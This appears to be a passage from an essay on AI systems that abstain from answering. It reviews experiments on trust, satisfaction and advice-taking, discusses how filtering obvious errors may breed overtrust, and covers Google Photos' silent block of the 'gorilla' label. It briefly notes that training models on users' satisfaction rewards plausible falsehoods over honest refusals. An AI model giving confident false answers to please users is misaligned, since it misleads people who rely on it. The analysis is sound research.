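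The wildlife AI withheld its whole answer, while the medical AI withheld part of its answer and showed the rest. This may be why deferral helped in the wildlife experiment but led to missed treatments in the medical one. The participants, tasks and messages also differed, so a direct test would have to vary only how much the AI withholds.

### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

In the experiment with ambiguous sentences, abstaining did not significantly reduce trust, even though the software gave no suggestion for a third of the sentences. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that abstaining need not harm a system's credibility. However, the software that gave wrong suggestions had the highest trust rating of the three, 5.88, and its users mostly couldn't tell that it was wrong. Because these mistakes didn't reduce trust, the experiment can't show whether abstaining is better than making a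 mistake that everyone notices.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate loss of trust. Each group had only about 36 people. Given the reported spread of ratings, a standard statistical estimate is that the abstaining software's trustworthiness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 points below to 0.3 points above that of the software that gave wrong answers. A 0.6-point loss would be about as large as the gap in ratings between mistakes on easy sentences and mistakes on impossible ones in the earlier experiment with these sentences.

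A larger and more recent experiment is less favourable to abstention. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate their satisfaction, from 1 to 5, with each of an AI's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Half of the answers were false but plausible. The AI declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group.

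Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Answers of either kind scored an average of 1.94 points higher than refusals, whereas correct answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. Participants rated false answers above refusals even though they judged the false answers to be less accurate than the correct ones.

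Satisfaction with one response is different from trust in a system, so this doesn't refute the trust argument. A nurse may be annoyed when software gives no result for a blurred photograph, yet trust the software more because it abstained. The participants also had no stake in the questions, which the researchers had chosen, and false answers did them no harm. On average, they rated the false answers only 0.82 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale, so they suspected many of them but could not be sure. An absurd answer would probably have scored lower.

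The result does give developers a reason to worry about training models on users' satisfaction with single responses, because a plausible falsehood will be rewarded more than an honest refusal. Kalai and colleagues found that accuracy scores already give models an incentive to guess, and this kind of training would add to it.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals make the remaining answers more credible by showing that the AI is careful. They found no sign of this. Participants rated the answers as equally accurate whether or not the AI sometimes refused. People with a strong need for definite answers also gave worse overall ratings to systems that refused.

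### Whether people accept later advice

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured whether people go on using a system, which ratings don't show. Each of the 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. For 242 participants, the AI withheld its advice on two decisions, selected at random from the third to the sixth. The other 213 received advice every time. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

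| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among non-experts was not significant in the main model, but the two groups' responses differed significantly (p = 0.016). Only a quarter of the participants counted as experts, so the 15-point rise among experts and the five-point fall among non-experts almost cancel out. A company that tested an abstaining system on a similar mix of users and looked only at the average would conclude that abstention made no difference.

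"Expert" here means people who rated their own financial skills highly. Their actual accuracy on the earlier decisions did not predict how they responded to abstention. Trained professionals usually have both skill and confidence, so reactor operators or doctors could plausibly respond in a similar way, but the experiment didn't include any.

Abstaining seems to have done more to prevent a decline in the experts' interest than to increase it. When their own first choice was poor, experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention or the equivalent point (60.6% with the abstaining AI and 56.7% with the other). Afterwards, the rates were 67.2% and 41.4%. Experts also reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that constant advice tires confident users, but they estimate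 that the difference in effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

Another possible explanation is that the experts tired of needless corrections rather than of constant advice. Where the abstaining AI withheld advice, the other AI recommended an alternative, even to participants whose first choice was just as good. Participants who always received advice therefore received recommendations that differed from their own choice about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once in the abstaining group.

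In reply, Wolczynski and colleagues show that among experts who always received advice, those the AI disagreed with more often did not accept less of its advice later. The comparison covers only 55 people. It is also hard to interpret, because the AI disagreed more often with people who made more poor choices, and those people had more reason to take its advice.

The AI never gave bad advice, so none of its abstentions prevented a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether an abstention does less damage than a visible error, though it can show that occasional abstentions need not put off confident users. The abstentions also made final answers worse. On the third to sixth decisions, 83% of final answers were good in the group whose AI abstained, compared with 91% in the other group. The AI withheld advice on half of these decisions, so if abstentions caused the whole difference,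 each one lowered the chance of a good answer by about 16 percentage points. The loss should be smaller for a system that withholds its least reliable advice.

More acceptance did not always lead to better decisions. Each decision had two good options, so switching between them did not improve the decision. On the last two decisions, experts with the abstaining AI ended with a good option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for experts who always received advice. Among non-experts, the figures were 85% with the abstaining AI and 90% with constant advice.

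### What the message should include

These experiments worded abstentions differently, but their tasks also differed, so comparing results between them reveals little about the effect of wording. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful. Bondi and colleagues showed people a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's uncertain prediction, both, or neither. The last two figures below are calculated from the averages they report.

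| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Notice and prediction | about 59% |

The notice helped, but showing the AI's prediction alone lowered accuracy overall. The researchers had selected the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Compared with no message, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points where it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. On these figures, showing the prediction would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right on more than 63% of deferred photographs, and before the selection it was right on 57.7%.

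The loss was larger than the gain because the photographs the AI got wrong were also harder for people. Without any message, people already agreed with the AI on 69.6% of the photographs it had classified correctly but only 44.9% of those it had classified wrongly, so it had fewer people to correct than to mislead.

These results are relevant to "selective friction", the proposal to show an uncertain prediction with a prominent warning instead of hiding it. When participants saw a wrong prediction without the notice, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, well below chance. With the notice, it stayed at about chance, so the warning reduced the harm. Hiding the prediction and showing only the notice gave the best results overall. Bondi and colleagues doubt that this pattern will hold for other data or for specialists. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the notice, but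 the messages affected them in slightly different ways.

Giving a reason for an abstention makes it more acceptable, at least when abstentions are rare. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the AI refused two of the 18 questions. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. People may become less willing to accept reasons as refusals become more frequent. Even with a reason, satisfaction stayed well below the middle of the scale.

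The reason for abstaining was either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. These reasons roughly correspond to novel and ambiguous inputs, respectively, and participants responded to both in the same way. The difference matters more to an operator, because a shortlist of faults helps only when the input is ambiguous.

Nahar and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how refusals are worded. Wester and colleagues found that short refusals without information frustrated people more than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred refusals with an explanation to direct refusals, but preferred a full answer to either. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, both studies concern refusals on safety grounds. A user who thinks an AI could answer but won't may respond differently from one who thinks it lacks the answer.

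A reason can also help people decide what to do next. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that an explanation should identify which parts of the input led the system to abstain. It considers this fairly trivial for outliers and more interesting for ambiguous inputs. For example, a reactor aid might report that falling pressure fits both a loss of coolant and a ruptured steam generator tube, and that it lacks a clear radiation reading to decide between them. The operator would then know which instrument to check. The experiments on refusals measured how people felt about being given a reason, so they can't show whether a reason this specific leads to better decisions.

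The medical experiment suggests also stating what the abstention doesn't mean. "The model defers to you" leaves a busy clinician to remember that the condition may still be present. "Heart failure not assessed: check for it separately" would remind her each time. This wording is untested, and understanding it may not be enough. Clinicians in the experiment confirmed that they understood the instructions before using the AI, but that didn't guarantee they would follow them later.

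Developers also have to describe the system's general policy accurately. Wolczynski and colleagues tested versions of their instructions on 360 people before the experiment. The final version told participants that the AI would offer advice only when it was highly valuable, and abstentions appeared as "No advice available." A user given this description of a real system could conclude that her own answer needs no correction whenever the AI abstains. If the system abstained because it didn't recognise the input, the abstention would give her no reason to think her answer was right.

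### Abstaining on cases that users find easy

If a classifier abstains instead of labelling a clear photograph of a cat "airplane", the user can still tell that the system can't recognise a cat.

She may draw the same conclusion from the abstention as from a mistake. In the earlier example, one obvious mistake raised the chance that a classifier was faulty from 10% to 53%. An abstention on an easy case would raise it as much if a faulty classifier were ten times as likely as a sound one to abstain there. If she believes sound classifiers also abstain on easy cases fairly often, and a faulty one is only three times as likely to, the chance rises only to 25%. How much trust an abstention preserves therefore depends on what users think it reveals about the system.

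None of these experiments directly measured how people respond when a system abstains on cases they find easy. Papenmeier and colleagues had their software abstain only on ambiguous sentences and left abstention on clear ones to future work. The random abstentions in the finance experiment must sometimes have fallen on decisions that participants found easy, but the results don't separate these from the hard ones. Nahar and colleagues rotated refusals across their questions regardless of difficulty. The closest evidence comes from the Thai clinics, where nurses were frustrated when the software rejected images that looked healthy to them, but the extra journeys for patients also contributed to their frustration.

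A small change to the earlier experiment on laptop and jacket sentences would test this directly. One group would again see eight wrong labels on easy sentences, and another would see the software abstain on the same eight. With ratings that typically vary by about one point between people, researchers would need about 175 participants per group, compared with 45 in the original experiment, for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference.

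## Whether hiding obvious mistakes makes people trust too much

Even if experiments showed that a "don't know" preserves trust that an absurd label would have destroyed, someone could still object that users were right to lose that trust. An obvious mistake is evidence of unreliability that users can see for themselves. An engineer who filters out absurd labels but leaves the believable wrong ones removes that evidence.

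### Trust that matches capability

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability (overtrust) leads people to rely on it when they shouldn't (misuse), while trust that falls short of it (distrust) leads them to reject useful help (disuse). One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground.

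Trust can also vary in how specific it is. An operator might trust a diagnostic aid on pump failures but not on steam leaks, or stop trusting it when a sensor fails. Obvious mistakes can help users develop specific trust because they show where a system fails.

Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." By this standard, a developer who finds that users trust a filtered system more must also show that their trust has moved closer to the system's true reliability. Lee and See report that trust depends heavily on an automated system's worst behaviour. A filter for absurd labels removes the worst mistakes users see, so it could raise trust by more than the change in reliability justifies.

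### What the filter removes

Suppose a classifier makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases, 20 of them obvious and 40 subtle. A filter withholds 100 answers, made up of 18 obvious errors, 6 subtle errors and 76 correct answers.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 1,000 | 900 |
| Obvious errors | 20 (2%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Subtle errors | 40 (4%) | 34 (3.8%) |
| All errors | 60 (6%) | 36 (4%) |

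The true error rate falls by a third, but the rate of obvious errors falls by about nine-tenths. Suppose a user has learned from the unfiltered system that one error in three is obvious. If she then sees two obvious errors in 900 answers from the filtered system, she will estimate six errors in total, or 0.7%. The actual number is 36, six times her estimate.

This matters because users have to check plausible answers to catch subtle errors, and the rate of subtle errors has barely changed. Suppose users reject every obvious error, check half of the other answers and find any error they check for. Without the filter, 20 of the 40 subtle errors get through. With the filter, 17 get through if users still check half. But if the cleaner record leads users to check only a quarter of the answers, about 26 get through. In this example, more errors get through than without the filter once users check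 less than about 41% of the answers.

### How failures affect checking

The experiment with laptop and jacket sentences showed that people judge accuracy partly by how obvious the mistakes are. Whether they also check less is a separate question. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor or check an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of complacency and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A busy operator may therefore stop checking without having decided that the system is reliable.

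*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested how experiencing an automated aid's failure changes how people check its advice. In the second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid named the cause and carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Before confirming, students could check the diagnosis against readings of tank levels and gas flows.

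For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave everyone either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20.4%) accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference was statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more student in the second group had accepted the diagnosis.

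Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen a single early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they opened nearly all of the readings they needed throughout. So users can regain trust in a system and still keep checking it.

A general warning did not have the same effect. According to Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same experiment, the researchers told every student that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should always check its diagnoses. The students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had all received this warning.

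Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to refute it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Users may therefore have checked less carefully than a log of what they opened would suggest.

These results only partly support the objection. The wrong diagnoses were believable, and students had to compare them with the readings to detect them. Students who accepted the early one could discover the mistake afterwards, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. The experiment therefore shows the value of discovering a believable mistake. Seeing an absurd one might instead lead people to think that the system's mistakes are easy to spot and that plausible answers need no checking, but the experiment did not test this.

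### Whether silence teaches people to check answers

If users learned as much from abstentions as from mistakes, a filter would do little to mislead them. The closest test of this is *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, which used a similar simulation with 24 engineering students and analysed results from 23. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults to one group. The other group saw no failures but was told they might occur.

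In the main session, the aid again missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% did not notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. Experiencing misses did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid later gave one, 74% of all the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups.

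Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite kind of training. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. In both cases, people seem to have become more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced.

A missed fault differs from an announced abstention because it makes it seem that nothing is wrong. With only 23 students, the experiment could also have failed to detect a moderate effect on diagnoses. But if people learn equally specific lessons from abstentions, a user who sees 100 abstentions will learn to deal with missing answers without becoming more suspicious of the 34 subtle errors.

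Those remaining errors may also be the most harmful. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice when an aid failed for the first time after repeated correct advice, and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. This is a reason to abstain on doubtful cases, but also to worry about errors that get past a filter when users have come to expect correct answers.

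### The label that Google Photos removed

In 2015, Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by what they show, labelled photographs of two Black people "gorillas". One of them, the software developer Jacky Alciné, publicised the mistake. Google apologised and removed the label.

Journalists later tested whether Google had restored it. *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (Simonite, 2018), in Wired, reported a test with tens of thousands of animal pictures. The service found many other animals but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked these terms. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (Grant and Hill, 2023), in the New York Times, reported that the app still could not find gorillas eight years after the mistake.

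Even a tiny chance of repeating the mistake could justify the block, because a label this offensive does great harm when it is wrong, while most users gain little from finding pictures of gorillas. But the block also withholds every correct "gorilla" label and prevents outsiders from knowing whether the underlying classifier has improved.

Users also had no sign that the service was abstaining. An empty search result suggests that a person has no pictures of gorillas, and the journalists discovered the gap only because they searched collections they knew contained some. The case shows that a company can hide an embarrassing error without users learning whether it has fixed the cause. Neither test measured users' trust, so the case isn't evidence that anyone came to trust the service too much.

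### Giving users other evidence

One reply to the objection is that abstentions also show users a system's limits. In the filter example, users would see that the system had no answer for one case in ten. This works only if the system announces its abstentions, and even then experiments give the reply only modest support. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, refusals did not change how accurate people thought the AI's other answers were. This is evidence against the objection, but it also means that refusals did not make people more cautious. People can also misread an abstention, as the clinicians may have done when the AI deferred to them.

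Developers can also log and count the withheld answers. If the filter normally catches 18 absurd labels per 1,000 cases and begins to catch 60, the inputs or the classifier have probably changed, even though users see no difference. The log contains only six of the 40 subtle errors, so to estimate the rest, developers need to check a random sample of the answers that users saw. If they checked 300 of the 900, they would expect to find about 12 errors, which would put the true error rate between about 2% and 7%, with 95% confidence. No experiment seems to have tested whether publishing such a log changes how users behave.

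There is more evidence for showing users how reliable a system is. Lee and See recommend showing a system's past performance and how it varies with the situation. In one experiment they cite, pilots used a display that predicted the paths of aircraft. Knowing that the display was not completely reliable helped the pilots adjust their trust and divide their attention between the predictions and the raw data. In another, brightness showed how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

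In Axios' *In AI we trust — too much*, the radiology researcher Matthew Lungren describes a study with similar results, in which Stanford physicians sometimes followed an AI's advice even when it was "pretty clearly wrong" but made fewer mistakes when they also saw an estimate of its accuracy. The article appeared before the study and gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The example also suggests that some users miss mistakes that developers would consider obvious. If so, leaving such mistakes visible protects those users less than the objection implies.

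Users' trust also depends on which error rate developers report. In the filter example, developers could truthfully report that only 0.2% of answers are obviously wrong, but this would encourage users to trust the answers too much. It would be more useful to tell them that 4% of answers are wrong and that nearly all of the wrong ones look plausible.

Finally, trainers can let people experience failures before they use a system for real work. Manzey and colleagues recommend considering this, and the experiments with engineering students tested it. A simulator can show trainees a believable wrong diagnosis without harming anyone, and the real system can still withhold absurd labels. The training would have to include both wrong and missing answers, because students who experienced only one kind of failure were no more careful about the other. The evidence comes from small groups of students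 in sessions of at most a few hours, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last for months or how often operators would need to repeat the training.

### The cost of too little trust

Leaving obvious mistakes visible as a warning can also do harm, because people may abandon a system that would have helped them. Suppose a user working alone gets 10% of cases wrong, or 100 in 1,000. With the unfiltered classifier in the earlier example, she accepts every plausible answer and judges the 20 cases with obvious errors herself. She then makes about 42 errors, 40 from the classifier and two of her own. With the filter, she makes about 44, because she has to judge the withheld cases herself.

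The filter therefore adds about two errors per 1,000 cases for a user who would have kept using the classifier anyway, but prevents about 56 for one who would have given up after seeing absurd labels. Averaged over all users, it reduces errors if it stops more than about 4% of them from giving up. This calculation assumes that nobody checks plausible answers. If users do check them, but check less once the filter is in place, the filter has to stop a larger share of users from giving up to reduce errors.

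Some people do reject a system they know performs well, like the students who staked their course credit on their own record instead of the machine's better one. Distrust can also sustain itself, because people who stop using a system don't see its later successes. Lee and See cite evidence that if a system is unreliable at first, people trust it and rely on it less even after it improves.

According to Axios, a pipeline spilled nearly a million gallons of crude oil into wetlands and rivers in Michigan in 2010 after operators repeatedly ignored critical alarms. Earlier false alarms had made them less responsive. The operators had plenty of evidence that the alarms were unreliable, but it did not help them recognise the ones that mattered.

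People may cope better with a fault they can predict. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant error, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This is a further reason to tell users where a system tends to fail. If they know a camera system often fails in fog, they can check its plausible answers in fog without distrusting it in clear weather.
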